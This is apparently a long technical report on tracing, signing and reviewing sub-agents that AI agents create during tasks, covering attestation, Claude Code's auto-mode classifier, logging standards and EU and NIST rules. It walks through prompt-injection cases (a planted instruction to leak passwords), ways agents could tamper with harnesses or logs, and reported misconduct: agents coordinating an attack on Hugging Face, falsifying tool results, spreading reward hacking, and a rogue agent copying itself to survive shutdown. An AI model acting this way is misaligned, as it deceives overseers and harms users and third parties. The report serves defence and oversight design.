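```
accept the definition if
    a trusted harness key signed the record
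    the policy version is current
    tools ⊆ {Read, Grep, Glob}
    the child cannot start children
    the child must end within 10 minutes
```

This rule does not cover the instructions, so it allows "Do propose commands to run." According to SLSA, a verifier may accept any value for a build setting if every possible value is known to be safe. This is also a good test of whether to leave an agent's instructions unrestricted. A child with a shell clearly fails, but an auditor that can only read one harmless folder and return a report comes close to passing, provided that the parent checks any commands in the report before running them.

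### Who holds the key

If the parent can use the signing key freely, a planted instruction can make it sign any definition, along with any claims about that definition. The signature then proves little more than that the parent requested the child.

SLSA's Build levels deal with the same weakness. At level 1, a record exists but is easy to forge. At level 2, a hosted build platform writes and signs the record. At level 3, the platform also prevents user-defined build steps from accessing the signing key. When an agent writes another agent, the parent corresponds to those build steps and the harness to the platform.

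*AgentKernel* (2026), a design for an agent operating system, follows the level 3 pattern. Its kernel holds the private key, and a parent can start a child only through the kernel. The kernel checks that the child's permissions are a strict subset of the parent's and issues an identity that expires no later than the parent's. A compromised parent can still request a harmful child within those limits, but it cannot forge the kernel's attestation.

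A signature made with a key held by the harness can therefore show that certain checks ran, as long as the agent cannot tamper with the harness. On a laptop, an agent's shell often runs under the same account as its harness, so the agent might read the key file or change the program that runs the checks. Kainan and Hershman assume the agent can influence the harness. They would capture the record there but have a separate delivery system decide whether to accept the work. Keeping the key on another machine or in a hosted service would also help.

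The harness should sign only what it has measured or checked. If the parent fills in a field such as "purpose: read-only audit", a signature protects that text from later changes but doesn't make it true. Alice's name in the record also doesn't mean that she read the definition. *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition* (2026) similarly warns against treating a signed build attestation as automatic proof of human authority.

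The model should not write the attestation either, since it could produce a convincing fake. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) describes attestations that a safety filter ran, which a proxy server attaches directly to the agent's reply.

Several independent services could also sign the definition. In *Governing Actions, Not Agents* (2026), an agent needs signed results from a test system, a code review and a security scan before it can deploy software. Each service has a key registered in advance. Each result includes an expiry time and the identifier of the request, so the agent cannot reuse an old result. For a generated file-auditor, one service could sign a statement that the tool list fits the reader role, and another that the auditor handled a set of test files correctly. The second check would probably be worth running for a definition shared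 by 40 children, but not for one that runs for four seconds.

### A true record of a bad definition

Suppose the planted line in `web.yaml` is an instruction for auditors to report any passwords they find, and the parent copies it into the new definition. The harness records the correct hash, parent, model and inputs. The tool list passes because the auditor only needs to read. Every field is true and the signature is valid, but the auditor leaks passwords.

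*AI Identity* (2026) explains that provenance can establish where an agent came from and how it was built, but not why it acts as it does. Software attestations have the same limit, and SLSA explicitly excludes code quality and deliberately malicious producers from its scope. Kainan and Hershman add that a valid signature does not show that a record is complete. It also cannot stop someone from deleting the whole record, so a system that relies on these records must refuse agents without one.

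Checking each part separately can also miss a danger that arises when the parts work together. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) gives the example of an agent that combines legitimate, individually attested skills to leak data.

### Why nobody can rebuild the text

Some software builds are reproducible, meaning the same inputs give exactly the same file. Independent builders can repeat such a build and compare hashes, which would reveal a false record from one builder.

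Running a model again usually won't reliably reproduce a definition it wrote. A language model writes one token at a time and normally picks each at random from a weighted set of options, so the same parent with the same conversation may write a different file-auditor on the next run. A setting that always picks the most likely token removes this deliberate randomness, but small rounding differences between servers can still change one choice, which can change all the text after it. The provider may also have withdrawn the model by the time anyone checks. A company that runs its own model on fixed software and hardware has a better chance of reproducing the definition.

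The 2026 survey *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* describes a proposal that makes reproducibility part of verifying a delegation chain. Its formal result is that one unverifiable agent undermines verification of every agent after it. So a generated agent near the top of a chain could make every agent below it unverifiable.

Keeping the generated text is enough for most purposes. Anyone can then hash the stored definition and recheck its tool list without asking a model to write the definition again. They can also reproduce the parts that ordinary code assembled, such as the prompts that a saved Claude Code workflow builds from a list of file paths.

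Even an exact reproduction of the definition would not have exposed the planted line, because the second run would read the same file and could copy the same instruction.

### Genesis: a birth commit after the tests

Zhao and Zhao (2026), in *Code Is the Body*, built a working system for recording an agent's descent. Their architecture, OurArk, is for personal agents that someone keeps for a long time. An agent's "body" is a Git repository containing its code, prompts, tools, skills and tests, while its memories and credentials stay outside. A program called Genesis creates new agents from existing ones. A person chooses the ancestor, a name and a mission, and Genesis then does the following:

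1. It checks that the ancestor's repository has no uncommitted changes, records the identifier of the exact commit, and finds the files and fixed dependencies that belong to the body.
2. It copies the files and replaces the ancestor's name where needed.
3. It writes the new agent's identity, mission, generation and parent.
4. It sets up an independent repository.
5. It installs the dependencies and runs the tests inherited from the ancestor. If a test fails or the run leaves unexpected changes, Genesis stops.
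6. It makes the birth commit, then a second commit that records the birth commit's identifier.

The last step takes two commits because Git calculates a commit's identifier from its contents, so a commit cannot contain its own.

All 29 of Genesis's tests passed, as did all 753 for Enoch, the reference agent. In a combined check, Genesis created a new descendant from the public version of Enoch and ran the inherited tests on it. The tests mostly use simulated services, so they show that the procedure works but not that the descendants behave well. Enoch descends from three earlier agents, Lucy, Adam and Seth, but that lineage is older than the record format and lacks exact birth records.

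Zhao and Zhao acknowledge that their lineage records are not tamper-evident. Someone who controls a repository could rewrite its history and present a false ancestor. This would be harder if the birth commit were signed with a key that neither the agent nor the repository's owner could use freely.

Genesis avoids the reproducibility problem by copying files and replacing text to make a new body, without asking a model to write one. The same ancestor, name and mission should therefore give essentially the same files. Models contribute later, when an agent proposes changes to its own body and a person decides whether to merge them. This process is far too slow for a child agent that lasts a few minutes, but a harness could follow the same order for a generated file-auditor by fixing the inputs, writing the definition, testing it and only then issuing the record.

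### WebAgents: checking again just before the run

Fenoglio, Gjoreski and colleagues (2026), in *WebAgents*, built and tested a way to publish an agent as a signed package that other people can run. The package, `agent.pkg`, contains a workflow, written instructions, data formats and requests for tools, but no executable code. Its publisher signs the hashes of the contents. The user's runtime, based on OpenClaw, checks the signature, then separately checks whether the user trusts the publisher's key. The package can only request tools, and the user decides which tools and which model it may use.

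The runtime fixes these choices in a Run Plan, which includes the hash of the exact package and the approved model, tools and data. Just before the run, it checks everything again and does not start if anything has changed. If someone rewrote the file-auditor's instructions between Alice's approval and the launch, the new version would not run until she approved a new plan.

The researchers ran three packages, which planned meetings, reviewed literature and booked flights with a fictional airline. Each worked unchanged with both a local and a hosted model. The researchers then tried 716 violations, including altered packages, untrusted keys and unapproved tools. The runtime blocked all of them and accepted all 295 harmless comparison runs. Without the final check of the Run Plan, the runtime caught only 30.9% of the changes made after approval.

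The perfect score applies only to violations from 61 templates based on the guarantees that the system declares. The tests used simulated models and services and did not cover a compromised runtime.

The automatic checks took a median of under half a second for every package, and verifying the signature took at most 0.39 milliseconds. For short-lived agents, cryptography therefore adds little delay compared with waiting for a person's approval, which the timings exclude.

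WebAgents is mainly about agents published in advance, although a package can start a worker for each item in a list. The signature then covers the workflow and its instructions but not the items, so a planted file name could still reach a worker. For a definition written during a task, the harness would have to act as the publisher and sign with its own key. Alice would also need to approve a general rule beforehand, since approving each package separately would make generating agents much slower.

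### The agent foundry: a child of two parents

The agent foundry exists only as a proposal. *Self-Aware Recursively Self-Improving Agents for Personal Singularity* (Yang, 2026) describes it as a service outside the agents' control that creates new agents on their owner's behalf. It could clone an agent, start a separate branch of it, specialise a clean template, or combine approved parts of two or more parents. An agent's lineage is a signed sequence of its releases.

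The child can inherit prompts, tested skills, tool descriptions and tests. By default, it does not inherit credentials, private conversations, signing keys or its parents' permissions. It gets a new identity and new keys, and its owner signs its goal. Its permissions start within this limit:

P(child) ⊆ P(parent A) ∩ P(parent B) ∩ P(owner-approved)

Suppose parent A is a file-auditor with {read}, parent B is a link-checker with {read, web}, and the owner has approved both permissions. The child starts with at most {read}. If it received every permission either parent had, it could read private settings and send them to a website, which the file-auditor could not do.

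The intersection is a safe starting point, but it works against the main reason for combining two specialists. A file-auditor with {read} and a notifier with {mail} have no permissions in common, so their child could do nothing. The owner would have to grant it both permissions, and the child's safety would then depend on the owner's judgement rather than on the rule.

The formula also does not stop the child from inheriting an instruction planted in one parent's stored prompt. Yang would quarantine automatically generated candidates until activation and limit how many the foundry can make. Signed lineages could help an owner find the descendants of a compromised parent. The paper reports no implementation, so there is no evidence yet of how well any of this works.

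### Tokens tied to a hash of the prompt

*Agentic JWT* (Goswami, 2025) uses a hash of an agent's definition as part of the agent's identity. This checksum is a SHA-256 hash of the agent's name, prompt, tools and settings. The company's authorisation server stores it at registration. When the agent later needs a token to use a service, a client library recalculates the checksum, and the server issues the token only if the result matches the stored one.

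*Agentic JWT Protocol* (2026), a draft specification from June, sets out what happens when a definition changes. Suppose the file-auditor gets a five-minute token at 10:04 and its parent adds a sentence to the instructions at 10:06:

| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| 10:06 | The checksum changes. The old token may continue to work, because the draft allows the server to cancel it but does not require this |
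| 10:09 | The old token expires. The auditor asks for another, and the server refuses because the checksums differ |
| 10:15 | Someone registers the new definition, and the auditor can get tokens again |
| After 10:15 | The server accepts only the newest version, so other auditors still using the old instructions cannot get new tokens |

The case in the last row could interrupt a reviewed system. Claude Managed Agents avoids this by letting each calling agent keep a fixed version of the agents it uses.

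An unchanged checksum also does not guarantee that a tool's code is unchanged. By default, the checksum covers a tool's name, description and parameters but not its code, although the draft has an option to include the code. An instruction planted in a configuration file does not change the checksum either, because the file is an input and not part of the definition. Under the draft, the server rejects a second agent with the same checksum, as a defence against impersonation. But a copy under another name would pass, because the agent's name is part of the hashed data and changing it changes the checksum.

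The server compares the stored checksum with one that the client library sends, and doesn't measure the running agent. An attacker who controlled the library could therefore change the prompt and keep sending the old checksum. The design adds a check on the library and a separate key for each agent, but the agent must not be able to access either.

Goswami has a pending patent application on the design. He built a Python version that blocked every attack in its tests and added less than two milliseconds. The paper appeared before the fuller evaluation. The draft is an individual proposal with no formal standing at the IETF.

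Goswami's *Secure Intent Protocol* (2025), in the first version of the draft, lists sub-agent creation among the problems OAuth does not handle. But a file-auditor sub-agent written during a task has no registered checksum, so the server will refuse it a token until someone registers it. In the reference implementation, registration requires an administrator-level token. If only a person holds that token, every new sub-agent has to wait for that person. If the harness holds it, the sub-agent can start at once, and the checksum identifies its exact definition in the logs, but possibly no one has read that definition.

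## Reviewing generated agents before, during and after a run

A generated definition can have a complete record of its origin even if no person has read it. People can read the definition before the sub-agent runs, have a reviewer or an automated system check the sub-agent's actions as it works, or examine the logs afterwards. Claude Code has controls at each stage, and Anthropic has published figures on how well some of them work.

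### The prompt before a workflow starts

When Claude has written a workflow, such as the `audit-settings` script, the command-line version of Claude Code shows the user the planned phases and asks whether to run it. According to Anthropic, the user can open the raw script before deciding, or attach a comment to a yes or a no. Another option starts the run and turns off the prompt for that workflow in that project, but Claude Code offers it only when someone runs a bundled, saved or plugin workflow by name, not for a script that Claude has just written. This makes sense because people can look up the script behind a saved name, while Claude may write a different script for the same request next time.

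Some sessions show no prompt at all:

| Session | When the prompt appears |
|---|---|
| `default` (now called Manual) or `acceptEdits` | Every run, unless the user has turned it off for that named workflow |
| `auto` | Only the first launch, or never if `ultracode` is on |
| `bypassPermissions` | Never |
| Non-interactive runs and programs built on Anthropic's developer kit | Never; permission rules, the classifier or the host program decide |

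In `auto` mode, a single approval counts as consent to every later workflow, including scripts Claude has not yet written. The lack of a "don't ask again" option therefore protects only users in the stricter modes, and fewer people now use those. Anthropic has made `auto` the built-in starting mode for interactive terminal and VS Code sessions. A team that wants a prompt for every workflow can probably get one by adding an "ask" rule for the workflow tool, since explicit "ask" rules still force a prompt in `auto` mode.

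The phase list also gives users little basis for a decision because it does not show the agents' prompts or tools. A user who wants to know whether the file-auditors can write files has to open the script, and according to Anthropic's documentation, the approval card in the desktop app has no button for opening it. A run also cannot pause halfway for the user's approval to continue. If Alice wants to see the list of files before 40 agents read them, she has to run each stage as a separate workflow.

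### How closely people read prompts

Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gave an earlier figure of 93%. Most prompts concern safe, routine commands, so a high approval rate does not by itself show that users are careless.

An experiment with 1,053 paid testers gives better evidence. Partway through a coding session, the experimenters replaced one prompt's text with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it, while `auto` mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. They refused only six commands that `auto` mode would have allowed, so adding tester approval for every command would have raised the number blocked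 from 937 to 943.

Anthropic published these results to support its change of default, and the testers were not working on their own projects. A developer with a live database to protect may read more carefully. But any long series of prompts could plausibly cause the decline over a session, and a parent agent with many sub-agents can produce a very long series.

None of these figures covers workflow scripts. The closest evidence is that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, compared with 3% of permission prompts. A workflow prompt is more like a plan because it appears once and describes a whole job, so people may give it more attention than a permission prompt. However, someone who rejects a plan may want the work done differently and may not have looked for dangers.

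### What the classifier checks

In `auto` mode, Claude Code first applies the user's permission rules, then approves reading and most file edits inside the working directory without using the classifier. The classifier reviews nearly everything else, including most shell commands and network requests. When a session enters `auto` mode, Claude Code also suspends any rule that approves sub-agents in advance, so the classifier reviews each delegation.

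The classifier checks a child agent at three points:

- Before the child starts, it reviews the task that the parent has written and can block the delegation.
- While the child works, it reviews the child's actions under the same rules as the parent's.
- When the child finishes, it reviews the child's work and final report before the parent reads the report. If it finds a problem, Claude Code still delivers the report but puts a security warning at the top.

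Anthropic checks the task at the start because the parent's instruction replaces the user's message in the child's conversation, where any task would look as if the user had requested it. The final check covers a child that began with a harmless task but then read a prompt injection.

A file-auditor that only reads files inside the project never triggers the middle check. If it copies the planted line about the backup folder into its report, the final check may add a warning. If the parent then tries to delete the folder anyway, the classifier can still block the deletion, because its default rules prohibit irreversibly destroying files that existed before the session. This provides a defence against the confused deputy problem, which tool lists and attenuation do not solve.

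The classifier receives the user's messages, the project's standing instructions and the agent's tool calls other than simple lookups, but not Claude's explanations or the contents of files and web pages. An agent therefore can't persuade the classifier to approve an action, and text planted in a file can't reach it directly. This restriction also means the classifier cannot always determine where the agent got a detail, such as the name of a job to cancel. A separate check scans incoming content and warns the agent if something looks like an injection.

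### Text that a script has computed

The classifier's hardest task is to decide whether the user authorised an action. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had consented to it. The user can lift some blocks by naming the exact action and what makes it dangerous, so it matters a great deal which text counts as the user's.

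Claude Code marks the prompts that a workflow script builds for its sub-agents as text that the script computed, and the classifier does not count them as requests from the user. Otherwise, a script or a planted file name could put "Alice has approved deleting the old settings" into a file-auditor's prompt and give that sub-agent permissions that Alice never granted.

This mark records the provenance of a single message. The harness applies it, so the parent's model can't choose it. Cai and colleagues' scheme for inherited memory lacked this kind of label. But the mark's only documented effect is on the classifier's decisions. The child still takes the text as its task, and may follow a bad instruction using actions that the classifier doesn't check.

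### Published error rates

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives results for an earlier classifier, which ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6:

| Test set | Number of actions | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tool calls by Anthropic's employees | 10,000 | 0.4% of harmless actions blocked |
| Dangerous actions that Claude had attempted in real sessions | 52 | 17% let through |
| Invented attempts to send data outside | 1,000 | 5.7% let through |

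The 17% figure matters most for daily use, but it is based on about nine missed actions in a small sample, so the true rate could easily be anywhere between 9% and 30%. Anthropic describes the classifier as a large improvement for people who would otherwise turn off all checks, but arguably worse for those who read every prompt carefully.

Later tests gave somewhat better results. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. Some of these attacks were new to Anthropic. The classifier missed 12% of them at first and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. The test sets differ, so these rates and the earlier ones do not form a single trend.

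In another test, Trajectory Labs made 720 prompt-injection attempts against three Claude models in `auto` mode, and none succeeded. This is limited evidence for the classifier, because recent Claude models themselves resisted nearly all attacks even in `bypassPermissions` mode, where only 0.09% succeeded.

False alarms can also add up in a large run. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. At a rate of 0.4%, harmless calls would produce 20 blocks after about 5,000 calls:

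20 / 0.004 = 5,000

If the harness adds up the blocks from all agents, a workflow of 1,000 agents would reach that number with five calls each. In a non-interactive run, where there is nobody to ask, the blocked action does not happen and Claude continues with the rest.

### Linking an action to a definition, a parent and a person

Suppose that a day after the run, someone finds a password from `config/web.yaml` in a shared report. Alice's team knows what happened but not why. To find out, they need a log entry for the action, with its time, its target and the identifier of the running agent. They need to be able to use that identifier to look up the exact instructions and task message the agent received, the agent that started it, and the person whose session it was. They also need to know whether a standing rule, the classifier or someone's click allowed the action.

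If the log records only each agent's name, the team can't tell the 40 file-auditors apart. Without a link to the parent agent, they can read the instruction to quote passwords but can't find out who wrote it.

OpenTelemetry, an open standard for recording what software does, could provide a common format for these logs. It records each operation as a span, a timed entry that can point to the operation that started it. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* defines one span for creating an agent and another for calling it. In a copy from April 2026, the fields answer Alice's questions only in part:

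| Question | Field | Does every span have it? |
|---|---|---|
| Which agent was it? | `gen_ai.agent.id`, `gen_ai.agent.name` | No, only where one exists |
| Which version? | `gen_ai.agent.version` | No, only where one exists |
| Which conversation did it belong to? | `gen_ai.conversation.id` | No, only when available on a call |
| What were its instructions? | `gen_ai.system_instructions` | No, the developer has to turn it on |
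| Who started it? | No field of its own; the links between spans may show it | No |
| Which person was responsible? | None among the fields for creating an agent | No |

These conventions suit registered agents better than generated ones. They describe the creation span as mainly for remote agent services, where a stored agent has an identifier and perhaps a version number. A generated file-auditor may have neither. Its most important property is the text of its instructions, which the conventions leave out by default, probably because instructions can be long or confidential. A log that fully follows the conventions may therefore not show what a generated agent was told to do.

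OpenTelemetry's conventions for recording agent activity are still changing. Greptime (2026) reports that version 1.41 added a span for calling a workflow and separated calls to remote agents from calls within one program. OpenTelemetry has since moved the conventions to a separate repository, and in August 2026 TrueFoundry, which sells software for running AI systems, still listed them as under development. Companies already build on them. For example, Honeycomb, a monitoring service, requires a conversation identifier so that it can group an agent's spans. A team that wants to investigate generated agents should record their instructions and add its own fields for the parent agent and the person.

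### Reconstructing what 1,200 agents did

The largest public reconstruction of agents' behaviour so far concerned agents that OpenAI had launched separately in a cybersecurity evaluation. In July 2026, about 1,200 of them, which should have been isolated from one another, communicated through an unsanctioned message board. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examines coordination among these agents. The problems with the records would be much the same for agents defined by other agents, although these agents were not defined that way.

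Two people from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They worked from about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, and 1.2 million entries on the board, which made up more than 70,000 messages and files. Their first set of transcripts was too narrow, so OpenAI later supplied all those that mentioned the board's address. The analysis used about $400,000 of model credits, which OpenAI provided free.

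Much of the work was linking records that weren't designed to fit together. The transcripts gave start and end times but not the times of individual actions, so the investigators estimated these and checked their method against 20 exact times from OpenAI. To check how complete the data was, they randomly sampled 100 messages and looked for the action that had written each one. Agents chose their own names on the board, and until the third visit the investigators mistook one agent's name for a project phase.

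The records were not fully reliable. Most transcripts lacked a small part of the agent's activity, and in about 7% of them agents had falsified some tool results, all in small and obvious tests. METR found no successful deletion of messages but could not rule it out. These problems are a strong reason to store logs where agents cannot write. Claude Code's classifier blocks attempts to change session transcripts by default, but a separate log server that accepts only new entries would be safer.

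There was far too much text for three people to read, so they gave most of it to GPT-5.6 Sol agents, which often managed their own sub-agents. These agents made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time. One agent missed a large amount of data for a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the models in the attack, and METR saw no deliberately misleading analysis from the agents but could not rule it out.

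One agent had taken on the role of coordinator and assigned work through the board. In 9 of 30 randomly chosen transcripts, the agent had received an assignment that led back to this coordinator. The coordinator had not launched any of these agents, so a parent field in every log entry would not have shown the connection. Logs need to record the messages that agents exchange as well as which agent started which.

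Even this investigation did not cover the causes of the behaviour or the quality of OpenAI's safeguards. METR has said a full inquiry into an incident could take weeks or months, The Decoder reports.

### When agents copy one another's cheating

Most reviews look at the definition, tool calls or final report of one agent at a time. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested what happens when agents can see one another's work. Its 17 preregistered experiments used about 20,000 agents, most of them running GPT-5.6 Luna. Each agent got a programming problem in which one test expected a wrong answer, so correct code could not pass. The instructions forbade writing code to fit the test and told agents to report a task they could not complete.

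Among agents working alone, 7% cheated. In teams with a shared record of earlier submissions, 94% of agents that saw a teammate's cheat that an automatic check had accepted then cheated themselves, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Reviewing each agent alone would have missed nearly all of this cheating.

In one of Vaid's experiments, adding an AI reviewer did not fully stop agents from learning to cheat from each other's work. The reviewer read every submission and approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but the cheats stayed in the shared record, nearly all of them labelled as rejected. Of the 172 agents who then saw them, 59 (34%) cheated as well. Vaid did not test whether removing rejected work from the record would prevent this.

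The cheating also spread through networks of 256 agents, each of which saw the work of six neighbours. After one planted agent had cheated, the share of other agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three more rounds. The share was 44% among agents with a cheating neighbour and 2% among the rest. When honest agents posted warnings, the overall share was only 12%. In teams, warnings worked much less well once a check had accepted the cheat, and 82% of agents then cheated despite having read one.

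Small changes in wording also mattered. When the instructions included a sentence saying that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, 30 of 68 lone agents cheated without having seen any cheating. In a comparison group without the sentence, 4 of 68 did. A reviewer would probably approve such a sentence, and a parent could easily write it into a child's prompt because it is true.

The results varied by model and task. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. On a second problem in the large networks, none of 3,055 agents cheated. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem with a broken test. All the agents had fixed instructions from the researcher, so the study is no evidence that generated agents copy cheating more than registered ones do.

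Agents that continued the same conversation cheated on the next problem in 70% of cases if they had seen a cheat accepted on the previous one, and in 32% if they had not. When a fresh agent took over with only written notes, the rates were 39% after an accepted cheat and 32% without one. This difference supports giving a child agent little of its parent's history. A fork in Claude Code resembles the continued conversation, while an ordinary sub-agent is closer to the fresh agent.

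### The case for a generated script

A workflow script makes some of this easier to review because it determines which results each agent receives. In `audit-settings`, each auditor gets one file path and none of the other auditors' reports. Reviewers can see from the script that a bad report isn't passed directly to another auditor, although agents that can write to the same folder could still influence one another.

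With turn-by-turn delegation, a person cannot review all the task messages in advance, because the later ones do not exist when the job begins. If Claude calls a registered file-auditor 40 times, the auditor has one reviewed definition and 40 unreviewed task messages. The generated script uses one template for all 40, and a person can read it before the first auditor starts.

People can also compare two versions. If Alice asks for the audit again next month, the only change in the script might be this:

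```diff
- agent(`Read ${path} and report outdated settings. Change nothing.`,
+ agent(`Read ${path}, report outdated settings and fix simple ones.`,
```

Alice can see from one changed line that all the auditors will now edit files. With turn-by-turn delegation, the same change would be spread over 40 differently worded messages, and she could find it only by reading them after the run.

Rerunning the script helps with testing and repair. Alice can try it on one folder before using it on the whole project. After the password leak, she can add "never quote passwords" to the template, relaunch the script and check whether the new reports omit them. The agents may still answer differently by chance, but they will have the same tasks in the same order, apart from the added sentence.

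All of this depends on someone reading the script, which a busy user in the middle of a job is unlikely to do, judging by the approval figures. A team would do better to review a useful script once, save it, and add the rule `Workflow(audit-settings)`, which approves that workflow by name. The shorter rule `Workflow` approves every script Claude writes. As with agents permitted by name, the team also has to control who can change the file.

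## Official guidance and law on agents created at run time

Few official rules cover agents that write other agents. The EU's AI Act is binding law, but it does not mention sub-agents. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and Singapore's government have issued voluntary guidance on agents, and the security organisation OWASP publishes a list of risks as industry advice. Most of this material is written for systems that can be described before they run, so companies have to decide for themselves how to treat a sub-agent created during a task, such as a file-auditor.

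### NIST and agent identity

In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), NIST began by asking companies whether an agent's identity data should be fixed or last only for a task. It also asked how to set least privilege when nobody can fully predict an agent's actions at deployment. The paper does not mention agents that create agents, but both questions apply to them directly.

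More than 600 responses followed, and NIST drew on them in *Back to the Future*, a blog post from August 2026. NIST recommends giving each agent its own identifier, credentials and permissions, tied to the user or system that operates it. It also recommends short-lived credentials for short-lived agents, and says authority should shrink as agents delegate it. Some of the designs described earlier conflict with this advice. A Hermes child uses its parent's API key, and a Pi child runs under the user's own account.

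A company could follow all this advice without anyone reading what a child agent is told to do. For example, it could give each of 40 generated file-auditors an identity and a five-minute credential for one folder. The post does not cover who may define a new agent or whether a person must approve the definition. NIST would probably not want an approval request for every auditor, because it warns that frequent requests lead users to click "allow" by reflex.

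In September, NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence, which builds example systems with technology companies, began working on agents in software development. FedScoop's *The zero-trust controls federal agencies need for autonomous AI*, an opinion piece by the head of a security company, describes an effort to show how to identify, authenticate and authorise these agents. Michael Ogata, a NIST computer scientist, says in GovCIO Media's *NIST Explores AI’s Role in DevSecOps* that the agents' actions should remain traceable to accountable people.

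The Center's draft guide, NIST's *DevSecOps Practices* (2026), was open for comment from 24 September to 9 November. Under one of its principles, work done with AI should get review comparable to that for changes people make, which would help with saved agents. If Claude adds a file-auditor agent to a team's repository, a colleague should review the file as they would any other. There is no obvious point at which to review an inline agent that nobody saves. The project also excludes AI bills of materials, the inventories of an AI system's components, which would have been a natural place to list generated agents.

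In October, NIST published ten principles in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026). According to Biometric Update's summary, *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, every agent should be traceable to whoever launched it, have minimal and revocable access, and leave a record that it cannot alter. The principles also separate what an agent is allowed to do from what it decides to try.

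"Whoever launched it" is ambiguous for a sub-agent created at run time. The main agent launched the file-auditor, but Alice launched the main agent. A record that stops at the main agent would identify nobody who could answer for the auditor, so it has to continue back to a person. NIST acknowledges that current standards do not fully meet every principle and plans a practice guide with working examples. Its newer pages use "super intelligence" instead of AI because of an executive order on federal terminology, so a project on "SI agents" is about AI agents.

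### Singapore's framework and the OWASP list

Singapore's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, which the Infocomm Media Development Authority published in January 2026, comes closer to addressing agents created at run time. It acknowledges that identity systems designed for single individuals work poorly when agents start sub-agents and pass authority to them. It also recommends giving each agent its own identity, recording delegations, and never letting an agent have more authority than the user it acts for.

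Under the framework, a company can tie an agent's identity to a person, a department or a supervising agent, so a parent could be recorded as the supervisor of its file-auditor. That makes the auditor easier to trace, but a parent agent can't be held responsible. The framework addresses responsibility separately, by recommending that companies assign responsibilities to people and require human approval for serious or irreversible actions. It doesn't specify whether creating an agent can count as such an action, though that should depend on the child's permissions.

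OWASP's *Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, from December 2025, covers inherited privilege in its entry on identity and privilege abuse. In one example, a powerful manager agent delegates a narrow job without narrowing the permissions, so the worker gets the manager's full access. Inline agents in Claude Managed Agents fit this description. In another example, agents trust a fake internal agent with a name such as "Admin Helper" because nobody verifies it. The entry on rogue agents describes a compromised agent that starts unauthorised copies of itself to survive a shutdown.

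In these examples, an unregistered agent is either an intruder or something an intruder created. A missing registration is a useful warning sign in a company that registers every agent. If a company's agents legitimately create hundreds of unregistered sub-agents a day, its security team needs another way to recognise an intruder, such as a signed record from the harness for every sub-agent it started.

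### What the AI Act expects someone to describe

The AI Act puts its most detailed duties on high-risk systems, such as those that filter job applications or serve as safety components in the electricity supply. An ordinary agent that audits files is not high-risk. The Act distinguishes the provider, which develops a system, or has it developed, and puts it into use under its own name, from the deployer, which uses it. A company that builds an agent for its own staff can be both.

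Several duties presuppose a system that someone has described:

- The provider must write technical documentation before the system goes into use, covering its purpose, design and oversight, and keep it up to date.
- The system must log events automatically throughout its lifetime, including events that help people identify risks or substantial modifications.
- The people who oversee the system must be able to understand its limits, disregard its output and stop it.
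- A substantial modification requires a new conformity assessment, the check that a system meets the Act's requirements. A change is substantial if the provider did not foresee it in the first assessment and it affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose.

In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the Council agreed to postpone the high-risk duties:

| Duties | Start date in the 2024 Act | Start date under the May 2026 agreement |
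|---|---|---|
| Providers of general-purpose AI models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| High-risk systems in listed uses, such as recruitment | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products, such as lifts | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The Act's logging duty requires a record of relevant events but does not mention the instructions that one agent writes for another, and common logging formats omit them by default. Without the instructions, nobody could tell whether a child agent's purpose had changed, which the logs are supposed to help establish. A provider could still argue that a list of agent names and actions is enough.

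### A new system, a change or ordinary operation

The European Commission's 2025 guidelines on the definition of an AI system and on general-purpose models do not address agents that create other agents. Under the guidelines, a company that modifies a model becomes the provider of a new model only if it does substantial further training, with an indicative threshold of one third of the computing power used to train the original. Writing a prompt for a sub-agent involves no training, so it does not make the company a provider of a new model. How the EU AI Act classifies the sub-agent itself is a matter of interpretation.

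A child could count as a new system, because the Act's definition is broad and sets no minimum size or lifetime. A file-auditor with its own instructions and tools could meet it. The company would be the provider, because only a person or an organisation can be one. But every high-risk child would then need its own documentation and conformity assessment before it started, which would in practice prohibit generating them. Treating a child as a new system makes more sense when the company saves it and offers it to other teams or customers as a separate tool.

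If the child is a change to the parent's system, the outcome depends on what the provider foresaw. Under the Act, providers are expected to document planned changes in advance. If the documentation states that the parent may create auditors with read-only tools, and the assessment tested a range of them, another such auditor would be hard to call unforeseen. A related exemption for planned changes may not apply, because its wording covers systems that continue to learn after release, and a parent that writes a new prompt may not have learned anything.

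It seems most workable to treat a child agent that stays within the documented purpose and limits as ordinary operation, like a search query that the system writes for itself. This reading also gives providers a reason to document real limits. It would be too generous if a provider wrote only that the agent "may use sub-agents", because almost any child agent would then count as foreseen.

### A clerk that creates a recruiter

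Suppose that in 2028 a company in the EU has an approved agent, the clerk, that checks whether job applications are complete and files them. The company built it from a commercial model and a harness it bought from another firm. The clerk can read applications and email applicants.

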